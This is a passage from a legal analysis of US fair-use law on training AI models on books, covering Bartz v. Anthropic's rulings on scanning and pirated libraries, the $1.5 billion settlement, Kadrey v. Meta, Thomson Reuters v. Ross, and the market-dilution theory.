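Alsup called Anthropic's use "even more clearly transformative" than the uses in *Texaco*, Google Books and *Sony*, where the number of copies rose by at least one. This implies that destroying the paper strengthened Anthropic's defence but was not essential to it. Yet he mentioned the destruction again under the third factor and in his final weighing of all four. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) calls destructive scanning a "key consideration" in the ruling. Alsup also relied on two purposes for the scanning, saving space and making the books searchable. A company that keeps both the book and the file saves no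 space, but it could still rely on searchability.

The other cases suggest that destruction matters less than what people do with the copies.

| Case | Source of the original | What happened to it | Who received the copy | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* | Free broadcast | No physical original | The home viewer | Yes |
| *Texaco* | Paid subscription | Kept in use | Company scientists | No |
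| Google Books | Borrowed from libraries | Kept | The public saw only short extracts | Yes |
| *ReDigi* | Bought | Deleted | New customers | No |
| *Hachette* | Bought or donated | Kept in storage | Online borrowers | No |
| *Bartz*, purchased books | Bought | Destroyed | Company staff | Yes |

ReDigi lost even though it deleted the original, while Google won with the original books still intact. The copiers who lost had mostly used their copies to supply additional people who might otherwise have paid.

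A company that locks the paper copy away and uses only the file would therefore have a reasonable defence. Leval thought that if Chickering had been the journal's subscriber and only user, an argument for making an extra laboratory copy "might have considerable force". A company where some staff read the paperback while others use the file would be closer to Texaco's position.

A company that scanned the novel and then resold the book would be the hardest to defend. Section 109(a) permits the resale, but the company would be keeping a file that no longer replaced a copy it owned. Every other AI company could then buy the same $8 paperback, scan it and resell it. Destroying the book prevents this, which is probably the best reason to give destruction some legal weight, though sealed storage would prevent it too.

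### Does the ruling reward destruction?

Internet Archive's *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025) welcomed Alsup's approval of format change but objected to the role he gave to destroying the originals, which it called a limitation. Internet Archive has an interest here, since it keeps the books it scans. But its concern is fair, because if two companies scan the same novel and only one destroys the printed copy, Alsup's reasoning gives that company the safer defence.

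In late July 2026, this became a public argument about rare books. The technology site 404 Media reported that AI companies were buying them in bulk. 财联社 (2026), a Chinese financial news service, said in *AI巨头成“焚书”祸首* that the books were published before 2022 and linked the demand to a shortage of human-written text as AI output filled the internet. Other coverage was more dramatic. Udinmwen (2026), in *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data*, described a data broker shipping millions of rare books to AI labs under secrecy agreements. Newkey-Burden's headline, *AI companies are destroying rare books* (2026), stated the destruction as fact.

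Court records document the scanning, but SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) found almost no verifiable sources for stories about the last copies of eighteenth-century texts going into shredders. The list that 2077AI sent to the Dutch bookseller Pieter de Vries contained mostly books from 2020 and 2021, from academic publishers such as Elsevier and Routledge. Such books can be hard to find second-hand without being treasures, and Bruggeman puts "rare" in quotation marks when he describes the debate.

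Anthropic denies acquiring or destroying rare or antiquarian books. The denial could be true even if it has scanned obscure modern books with few surviving copies, since booksellers might not call those books rare.

Alsup found that Anthropic catalogued the books it acquired, and his order lists nine titles by Bartz, Graeber and Johnson among the scans. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, is therefore not quite right to argue that no record shows which titles the company took, so nobody can prove or trace a loss. But the catalogue is private, so outsiders cannot use it to test Goldin's fears or Anthropic's denial.

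The ruling gives companies a copyright reason to destroy a book after scanning it only if the book is still in copyright. Anyone may scan an eighteenth-century book and keep both the paper and the file, because its copyright expired long ago. Books still in copyright include out-of-print ones that survive in small numbers. Destroying the paper copies and keeping the scans internal both helped Anthropic in court. If a company does the same with a scarce book to protect its defence, the public could lose access to the book even though a good scan exists.

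However, Anthropic chose destructive scanning in 2024, before Alsup had ruled on it, so his ruling did not create the practice. Section 109(a) has long allowed owners to destroy their books for any reason. Companies can also scan books without destroying them. Internet Archive's operators scan each page of a book and then store the book, and by the time of *Hachette* its website hosted more than 3.2 million digital copies of copyrighted books.

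财联社 reported that Elon Musk responded to the rare-books reports by saying he had asked SpaceXAI, his AI company, to scan books without damaging them. His statement does not show how the company actually scans its books. If SpaceXAI follows the instruction, it will treat books better than Anthropic did but have a weaker argument under Alsup's reasoning, at least for books in copyright, because its files will not have replaced the originals. A court could avoid this odd result by treating a book in sealed storage the same as a destroyed one.

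### What Alsup left undecided

Anthropic's contractors may have made their own copies while converting the books to digital files. Neither side raised the matter, so Alsup did not rule on it, but it could be important in another case. If a scanning company kept the page images after delivering them, a business that had not bought the book would have a second digital copy. Alsup's point about one copy replacing another would then no longer describe the facts.

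The judge also denied Anthropic summary judgment on copies that its staff, including engineers, had made from the library for purposes other than training. Anthropic had the burden of proof, but the record did not show what the engineers' copies were for. He wrote that on this subject Anthropic had "dodged discovery", the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

Under Alsup's reasoning, the owner of the $8 novel may replace it with a file, store the file indefinitely and search it. If an engineer then copies the file for another product, the company has to justify that copy separately.

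## Does training on the file depend on having bought the book?

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that copying the books to train models was fair use because of the purpose of training. He applied the same reasoning to bought and pirated books, so his ruling on training did not depend on whether Anthropic had bought them. Whether Anthropic could keep the library copies did depend on whether it had bought the books.

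### Four kinds of training copy

Alsup sorted the training copies into working, cleaned, tokenised and compressed copies. The tokenised copy represents the text as numbers, called tokens. Anthropic used this copy in training to find statistical relationships among trillions of word fragments.

The authors said that the compressed copy remained in the finished model. They argued that the model had memorised their books almost word for word and could have reproduced them on request. According to one exhibit, the models had memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Alsup assumed that the authors were right about this, so he in effect held that training was fair use even if the model contained nearly complete copies of the books.

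But Alsup also relied on those copies staying inside the company. Claude's users did not interact with the model directly, because other software filtered their prompts and the model's answers. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy of their work. Alsup wrote that if users had, the authors "would have a different case", and that they remained free to bring one.

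An author who finds Claude reproducing pages of her novel can therefore still sue over that output. The ruling would also be less helpful to a company that lets anyone download its models, because the company could not make outsiders use its filters.

### Why Alsup called training transformative

Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text so that its model could generate new text in response to new prompts. People ordinarily buy a novel to read it. Alsup considered the two purposes about as different as they could be and called training "spectacularly" transformative.

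The authors first argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, so they should be able to stop Anthropic from using their books for it. Alsup used the same comparison to reject their argument. Readers may have to pay to get hold of a text, he wrote, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

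The plaintiffs also argued that Anthropic meant the models to memorise the creative parts of their books. Alsup replied that a person could read all the modern classics, memorise them and imitate a blend of their best writing without infringing copyright. Copyright does not protect the methods and principles that a book illustrates.

Finally, the authors argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do. Alsup answered mainly that an earlier decision against an AI company was different, because that company's tool searched for court opinions and did not write anything. He did not explain why the law should treat copying by a computer like reading by a person.

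### Is training like reading?

The comparison between training and reading is weakest on exact copying. In law, a copy has to be fixed in a tangible form. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held that the printouts and computer files engineers had made while studying a video game met that definition. A tokenised file is also a copy in this sense, unlike a reader's memory of a novel.

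Training also differs from human reading in scale. Alsup found that Anthropic would need millions of books for each model if it trained on books alone, and hundreds of thousands if books were a small part of the mix. Either number is more than anyone could read. A model can also write for all of Claude's customers at once, which is more than a person who learns from novels could write.

Then there is permanence. People forget most of what they read, but Anthropic planned to keep its files forever.

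A defender of the ruling can accept all of this, because fair use exists to excuse copying. The copies made in training show only that Anthropic needed the defence. Courts have excused exact and complete copies before, including ones the copier kept, when the public did not receive a substitute for the work. Alsup also treated the permanent library as a separate use that training did not justify.

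This is a good reply, but it limits what the comparison can show. The comparison shows that authors have no right to control what other people learn from their style and technique, but not that a company may copy their books to extract those things. Alsup needed his other two points to justify the copying, that training had a different purpose from reading and that no infringing text reached the public. The reply is weakest on scale, because the amount a model can write bears on the market for books. Alsup rejected that concern under the fourth factor, where he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write.

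### How much copying was reasonable

The second factor, the nature of the work, counted against Anthropic here too. Alsup decided the third, the amount taken, in Anthropic's favour, even though it had copied whole books. He thought the amount copied mattered less than the amount the public could see and use as a substitute, and the authors had not alleged that the public could see any of the copied text.

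He took more seriously the argument that Anthropic did not need these particular books. He thought a copier's case is strongest when it can achieve its purpose only by borrowing from a specific work, and weakest when it could have managed without that work. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none.

The law requires only that copying be reasonably necessary. Training a model takes billions of words, so Anthropic had to use a great many works, and Alsup thought using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

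This part of the ruling is hard on individual authors because Anthropic could have replaced any single book with another, so almost no author could show that it should have left theirs out. The reasoning also makes each copy easier to justify as the total grows. Alsup's point about what the public could see is more convincing, and it would apply equally to a company that trained on ten books.

### What the purchase changed

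Alsup's ruling produced four results:

| Source of the book | Library copy | Training copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bought and scanned | Fair use, because the file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned | Fair use, because training was transformative |
| Pirated | Not fair use, because Anthropic had no right to keep any copy | Fair use, because training was transformative |

Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models on lawfully acquired books and on parts of Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. He made no exception for those three collections when he held that "the training use was a fair use". Some summaries describe the training ruling more narrowly. Merchant & Gould's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review* says that it concerned "lawfully acquired and digitized books".

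He summarised the decision just as broadly a few months later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). A company that trained on a pirated novel could therefore defeat a claim over the training copies and still owe damages for the download.

Alsup's ruling on the library copies depended on whether Anthropic had paid for them. He found that the pirated downloads had plainly displaced demand for the authors' books, "copy for copy".

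Anthropic pirated Bartz's novel *The Herd*, then bought and scanned it. The purchase helped justify the scan but did not excuse the earlier download, although Alsup said the purchase might affect the damages. He listed another of Bartz's novels, *We Were Never Here*, as scanned but not as pirated, so on his findings Anthropic was entitled to keep the file and train on it.

### Can training excuse a pirated download?

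Anthropic argued that it could download pirated books because it needed copies to train its models. Alsup doubted that this need could justify any company in pirating a book that it could have bought or otherwise obtained lawfully. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used the file for a transformative purpose and then discarded it.

Alsup did not base his decision on this view, however. He rejected Anthropic's defence because it had kept its pirated books as a general library, including books it never used for training or had stopped using. If a company downloaded a pirated novel, trained on it and promptly deleted it, another judge could therefore disagree with Alsup's view of that conduct without contradicting his ruling. Alsup also noted that the books were available to buy or borrow, so he might have been more sympathetic if Anthropic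 had wanted a text it could not get lawfully.

Alsup did not rely on bad faith either. Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it had acted in bad faith, but he understood recent Supreme Court decisions to mean that judges should examine what a copier did with a work, not what it intended. He considered the downloads unfair because they gave Anthropic a permanent library it had not paid for.

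The Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a stricter approach in an older decision against the games company Atari (Tener, 1993, *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*). Atari had used an illicitly obtained copy of Nintendo's source code to work out how a Nintendo program functioned. The court held that this "taints" copying that would otherwise have been fair use.

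If a judge applied the same idea to AI, copies made from pirated books for training would probably be unlawful too, and fair use would require lawful access to the book. Alsup observed that the Ninth Circuit had not yet reconsidered the role of bad faith in light of the Supreme Court's newer decisions, so the stricter approach may still be viable.

### Borrowed books and bought cartridges

Google Books shows that a company does not always have to buy a work before copying it. Major research libraries chose books to lend to Google, which scanned more than 20 million of them without the copyright owners' permission. Google kept the page images and let the public search the text for free. It also let the libraries download copies of their own books, and they downloaded at least 2.7 million.

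In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Google's copying of books for its search tool was fair use. The search results gave people information about the books without providing a substantial substitute for them. A search showed at most three extracts from a book, each usually an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked one page in ten from display.

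Google neither bought nor pirated the books it scanned. Alsup stressed that the libraries already held authorised copies and that Google made each scan for a fair use. Anthropic argued that it too could have borrowed books or bought used ones, so the authors had lost nothing they were entitled to. Alsup replied that Anthropic had done neither when it built its pirated library.

*Sega* shows that buying a work is not enough. Accolade made video games and wanted them to run on Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence from Sega but decided against it because Sega would have become the exclusive manufacturer of all its games. Accolade then bought a Genesis and three game cartridges, converted their code into human-readable form, and studied it to find out what the console required.

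Accolade's employees said that only about 20 to 25 bytes of each game, out of 500,000 to 1.5 million, came from Sega. But Reinhardt held that copying at an intermediate stage can infringe copyright whatever the final product contains. The court also rejected Accolade's argument that section 117, the exception for owners of computer programs, covered its copying.

Accolade won on fair use instead. It had a legitimate reason to study the code, and copying the code was the only way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. It worked from cartridges it had lawfully bought, but it still had to justify every copy it made.

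Anthropic cited *Sega* to argue that a court should look only at the final use. Alsup read the case as requiring courts to consider the early copies separately, and he noted that Accolade had bought the cartridges it copied. The case gives Anthropic limited help even on training. Accolade wanted technical information that it could not get any other way, whereas Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen books for their expression and could have trained without them.

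Together, the two cases suggest that buying a book is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair use. A lawful source matters more, and buying is one way to get a lawful copy.

Suppose the company borrows the $8 novel from a library, scans it, trains on the file and returns the book. Not having bought the book should not defeat its argument about training. But the company would own no paper copy for the file to replace, so it could not use Alsup's reason for letting Anthropic keep its scans. It would have to justify the scan by the training alone, and would be wise to delete the file afterwards. Buying the novel would give the company a much better argument for keeping the file.

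### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left the claims over the pirated library for a jury to decide, in a trial due to begin on 1 December 2025. He said the authors had "a strong case on the downloading". Damages could range from $200 per work, if Anthropic proved that its infringement was innocent, to $150,000 per work, if the authors proved that it was wilful. For the 482,460 works listed in the settlement, the maximum would have come to about $72 billion.

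The parties reached terms on 25 August 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest. This came to roughly $3,000 per work before costs and legal fees, or four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The settlement covers only the works on an agreed list. Each had to meet these conditions:

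- Anthropic had downloaded the book from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror.
- The book had an ISBN or an ASIN, which is Amazon's product number.
- Someone had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- That registration also came before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.

Copyright owners of books outside the list got no money, but they also gave up no claims. They include the copyright owners of any book that Anthropic bought and scanned but never downloaded from those two sites.

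In the settlement, the copyright owners of listed books gave up all claims about past "AI inputs", which Alsup described as pirating and copying their works up to the point of any output. This wording seems broad enough to include earlier scanning and training, although the payment was for piracy. The owners kept their claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025, so the settlement does not license future training on their books.

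Anthropic must also destroy its copies from the two shadow libraries, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It stated that neither collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's finding that it had trained models on parts of both, since those models may not have been released commercially.

One objector wanted the settlement to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection because the request went beyond the settlement's scope, so her decision does not show whether she agreed with Alsup about those books.

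The *Status Report* (2026) from class counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic put the first payment at about $2,203.56 per work, which many authors will have to share with their publishers. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, this instalment is about 70 per cent of the total award, and payments should begin in the week of 23 November 2026.

### No appeals court has reviewed the purchased-book rulings

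Anthropic won on the scanned books and on training, so it had no reason to appeal those rulings. Before trial, it tried to appeal its loss on the pirated library. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025), Anthropic wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether courts should judge fair use by a company's "ultimate purpose". Alsup refused permission on 12 August 2025.

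Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review his decision to let the authors sue on behalf of a class. Both sides had filed written arguments, but they settled before the court ruled on the request. The review would have addressed the class action, not whether scanning or training was fair use.

Bartz, Graeber and Johnson could have challenged the rulings on purchased books after a final judgment, but they settled instead. Class Counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that no class member or objector had filed a timely appeal against the settlement. The only two timely appeals came from lawyers left out of the fee award. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that one notice was worded as an appeal of the whole judgment, including earlier orders. But the firms that filed it said they would focus on fees, and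 the settling parties treat both appeals as only about fees.

Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said after the final approval that the training ruling "remains the law today", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). No higher court has overturned the ruling, but a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Some authors and publishers who left the settlement are still suing Anthropic separately, and an appeal in one of those cases could give the Ninth Circuit its first chance to decide whether Alsup was right.

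## Have other courts agreed that training is fair use?

AI companies have won two of the three main US lawsuits to decide whether training is fair use, and lost the only one that has reached an appeals court. Both wins came from trial judges in the same California district, two days apart in June 2025. The second judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful.

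Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three trial-court rulings in a July 2026 summary. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and two neighbouring states, has since upheld one of them.

| Ruling | Level | Winner on training | Main ground | Did lawful access matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Delaware, 11 February 2025 | Trial | Copyright owner | Ross built a competing product | Paid access did not save Ross |
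| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, 23 June 2025 | Trial | AI company | Training was transformative | Not for training, but it did for the library copies |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, 25 June 2025 | Trial | AI company | Training was transformative, and the authors could not show market harm | Very little |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Third Circuit, 29 September 2026 | Appeal | Copyright owner | Ross had a similar purpose and competed directly | Paid access did not save Ross |

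Courts have sided with AI companies on fair use in both cases on language models and books, though Meta's win was narrow. The only appeal did not favour the AI company. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) overstates the split in reporting that two San Francisco judges reached "opposite rulings". If those judges are Alsup and Chhabria, both found the training in front of them to be fair use, but for different reasons.

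### A portrait of Prince

All three trial judges had to apply a test for transformative use that the Supreme Court had recently tightened. In 1994, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Court had asked whether a copier added "new expression, meaning, or message". Almost any adaptation does, including a film of a novel, so a broad reading of that phrase threatened the author's exclusive right to prepare derivative works.

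The Court dealt with this problem in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 for one-time use of her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made the illustration and 15 other pictures from the same photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of the others, *Orange Prince*, on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

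The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by turning a portrait of a vulnerable man into a comment on celebrity. The Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith on the first fair use factor, the only one it considered. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a new meaning is not enough by itself. A court must ask how much, if at all, the copier's purpose differs from the original's, then weigh that difference against the use's commercial nature. Goldsmith's photograph and *Orange Prince* were both portraits that magazines paid to print with stories about Prince. If a commercial use has a purpose that close to the original's, the copier needs some other good reason for copying.

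Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought the majority gave too little credit to what Warhol added and that its ruling would make it harder for artists to build on earlier work.

*Warhol* helps authors because judges weighing the first fair use factor must now consider competition as well as whether a model produces new text. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that the decision significantly undermines the older cases AI companies rely on.

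But much depends on how a judge describes the purpose of training. Measuring statistical relationships between words is nothing like the purpose of a novel, but building a product that writes stories for people to read is much closer to it. *Warhol* doesn't settle which description is right, although the Court did look concretely at what the magazine was paying for.

The decision also supports judging each use separately. The Court considered only the 2016 magazine licence and did not decide whether Warhol had been entitled to make the picture. Alsup likewise judged Anthropic's library separately from its training.

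Both California judges found training transformative despite *Warhol*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, though they disagree sharply on other issues. That seems accurate, but the consensus included very few judges and does not extend to an AI product built for one market.

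### A search engine trained on headnotes

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question in ordinary English, and the software returned relevant passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. The software needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions.

Thomson Reuters had suitable material in Westlaw, its legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each to the passage it comes from. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) recount that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence and that Ross turned to an outside supplier.

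The supplier, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware's federal district court, left fair use to a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025. He compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the original opinions, and found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them.

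Ross won the second factor because the headnotes involved only modest creativity, and the third because its customers never saw them. On the third factor, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas looked at how much of the copied work became accessible to the public, as Alsup later did.

Thomson Reuters won the other two factors, which decided the case. Bibas did not consider Ross's use transformative, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival to the service they came from. On market harm, he counted both the market for legal research platforms and a potential market for "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI training, copyright infringement and fair use*). He considered it enough that a market for such data might develop.

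Ross cited *Sega* and similar cases about intermediate copies of software. Bibas answered that those cases involved computer code and that the copying in them had been necessary. Ross had about ten million opinions and could have paid people to write questions directly from them.

Of the three lawsuits, Thomson Reuters v. Ross comes closest to testing whether paid access permits training. LegalEase subscribed to Westlaw, so nobody had to download anything from a shadow library. A subscription comes with terms that a printed book lacks, and Thomson Reuters also sued Ross for interfering with a contract. But Bibas's reasons for rejecting fair use did not depend on the contract, and would have applied equally if Ross had taken the headnotes from second-hand volumes of West's printed law reports.

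### The first appeal

The Third Circuit agreed with Bibas in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose", a phrase from *Warhol*.

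The evidence of competition was unusually clear. Ross's advertisements compared its product with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Commentators disagreed about the ruling immediately. The Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) titled an article *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to knowledge, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a statement when there are very few ways to express its idea. That objection has some force for headnotes, whose editors generally follow the court's own language, but it would be of little help to a company that had copied novels.

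There are good reasons not to apply the decision directly to Anthropic. Ross's software didn't generate text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that Ross copied fairly uncreative summaries and competed more directly with the copyright owner than the companies in the language-model cases do. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges took care to distinguish generative AI, though lawyers expected others to test the limits of their reasoning almost immediately.

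Ross's loss should still worry AI companies, because it means a company can fail to show fair use even if its product never repeats the copied work, at least when customers buy that product instead of the copyright owner's. Alsup relied heavily on the fact that no infringing text reached Claude's users, but Ross lost even though no headnotes reached its users. An author would have a harder time than Thomson Reuters in showing that kind of substitution, since few people subscribe to Claude instead of buying a particular novel.

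The Third Circuit is open to some fair use defences. In April 2026 it held that UpCodes, a website that republished privately written building standards word for word after governments had adopted them as law, was likely to succeed in such a defence. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) points out that the standards' owner had failed to prove market harm, whereas Thomson Reuters had much more concrete evidence of it.

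Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360 reported in *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). Ross, which closed in 2021 but has kept fighting the lawsuit, plans to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of such petitions. For now the panel's decision binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York.

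### Meta wins with pirated books

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Like Anthropic, Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries. The case did not involve purchased copies.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. He found the training highly transformative and therefore thought the authors had to win decisively on market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains. He considered three ways Llama might have harmed them.

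The authors argued that Llama could repeat their text, but tests had produced no more than 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called this circular, because a company owes such a fee only if it needs permission to train, which was the question he had to decide. Alsup had rejected the same claim. Bibas, by contrast, had counted the effect on a potential market for training data in favour of Thomson Reuters.

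The third possibility was market dilution, the theory that AI output harms a book's market by flooding it with competing works, even when no output copies the book. Chhabria thought the authors could have won on this theory, but they had barely mentioned it. Meta, which had the burden of proving fair use, offered expert evidence that Llama had not affected sales of the authors' books, and the authors offered no evidence to rebut it.

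Chhabria stressed that his decision covered only these thirteen plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. Contreras puts it more bluntly, writing that training is "usually not fair use" but Meta won because of "poor lawyering". This summarizes the opinion fairly well, but Chhabria's general remarks about training were not necessary to the result, so other judges can accept the ruling without adopting them.

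Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about piracy. Alsup had treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use from training, with no good justification. Chhabria thought that Meta had downloaded the books in order to train on them, so the downloads shared the training's transformative purpose. He accepted that piracy could count against a company if its downloads helped to sustain the pirate sites, but the authors had no evidence of that. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

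Meta won even though it used pirated books, and Ross lost even though it had paid for access. The judges in both cases cared much more about the product's effect on the copyright owner's market than about how the company had obtained the work.

### Schoolchildren and spy novels

Alsup had dismissed dilution in a few sentences. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage new works and does not protect authors from competition.

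Two days later, Chhabria called Alsup's comparison to children learning to write an "inapt analogy". He argued that a language model lets one person produce countless books with very little time or creativity, while a child who learns from good books may eventually write a few, each taking a great deal of work. He objected that Alsup had used the comparison to brush aside what Chhabria considered the most important of the four fair use factors.

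He did not think every author would suffer equally. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, *Master of the Senate*, would probably keep its readers because it is near the top of so many people's lists, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not. He expected ordinary romance and spy novels to be vulnerable too.

Chhabria is more persuasive about schoolchildren. The comparison fails on scale, which matters when asking how many competing books will appear. But Alsup could still make a serious objection without the comparison. The author of a spy novel has never had the right to stop others from writing spy novels. If harm from books that copy nothing counts against fair use, authors might seem to gain some control over a whole genre.

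One reasonable reply is that a rival novelist who copies nothing does not need a fair use defence, so the effect of her book on the market never comes up. An AI company that has copied the author's novel does need one, and section 107 requires the court to consider "the effect of the use upon the potential market". The statute does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. Still, courts have usually looked for a substitute that delivers some of what the author wrote, as the Second Circuit did in the Google Books case. Counting dilution as market harm would be a real extension of that approach.

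Causation is a harder problem for authors. A model trained on a million books would write much the same spy novels if the company had left one of them out. A court can partly avoid this difficulty by considering the effect of copying all the books together, because the Supreme Court has said that the fourth factor covers what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. But the author would still need to show that the copying made a difference. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write spy novels that readers liked nearly as much, most of the competing novels would have appeared anyway.

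Answering this question requires experiments and sales data, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* supplied neither. None of the four rulings went against an AI company because of dilution. Thomson Reuters lost customers to a single service that lawyers could use in place of Westlaw, not to a large number of new works.

### What the $8 does not cover

Suppose three companies train identical models on the $8 novel. One bought it second-hand, another borrowed it from a library, and the third downloaded it from LibGen. If readers then turn to AI-written novels and buy fewer written by people, the author loses the same number of sales in all three cases, because the models can write the same things.

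Alsup found that each pirated download had displaced demand for a copy. A company that buys its copy avoids that harm, but the purchase does not prevent dilution, which concerns later sales to other people. If an author earns $2 on each new copy and competition from AI reduces her sales by 500 copies a year, she loses $1,000 a year. She earns $2 once if the company buys a new copy and nothing if it buys a used one.

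Project Panama would therefore not protect Anthropic's training against a well-supported claim of dilution. It would still help Anthropic defend the scans, since a file kept in a private library does not compete with anything. To defend the training, the company would need evidence that its models do not significantly reduce sales of books like the author's. Without that evidence, it would need a licence.

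Chhabria did not expect this to stop AI development. He wrote that if the companies need copyrighted books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had endorsed the dilution theory about seven weeks before Chhabria ruled. It did so in a pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, the third part of its report on copyright and AI, released on 9 May 2025.

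The Office said that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). It thought non-commercial research was likely to be fair if the model could not reproduce parts of the works in its output. It thought the defence was unlikely to succeed for a company that copied expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when it could reasonably have obtained licences.

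The Copyright Office said that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against fair use but not settle the question. This position falls between those of the two California judges, since Alsup was harsher about pirated downloads and Chhabria gave piracy almost no weight. In the Office's view, a company that buys its books avoids having piracy count against it but still has to defend its use on other grounds.

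The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but concluded that the fourth factor covers any effect on the market for a work. It also concluded that the speed and scale of AI output pose a serious risk to works of the same kind as the training data. It counted lost licence fees as harm where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop, a position closer to Bibas's than to Alsup's or Chhabria's.

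The day after the report's release, the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. She sued, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed her to return to work while the case continued. The Office had said that it would publish a final version and expected no substantive changes. No version binds judges, so the report will influence them only as far as they find its reasoning persuasive. The reasoning on dilution is quite good, but the Office had no more sales data than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*.

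### Cases waiting for a decision

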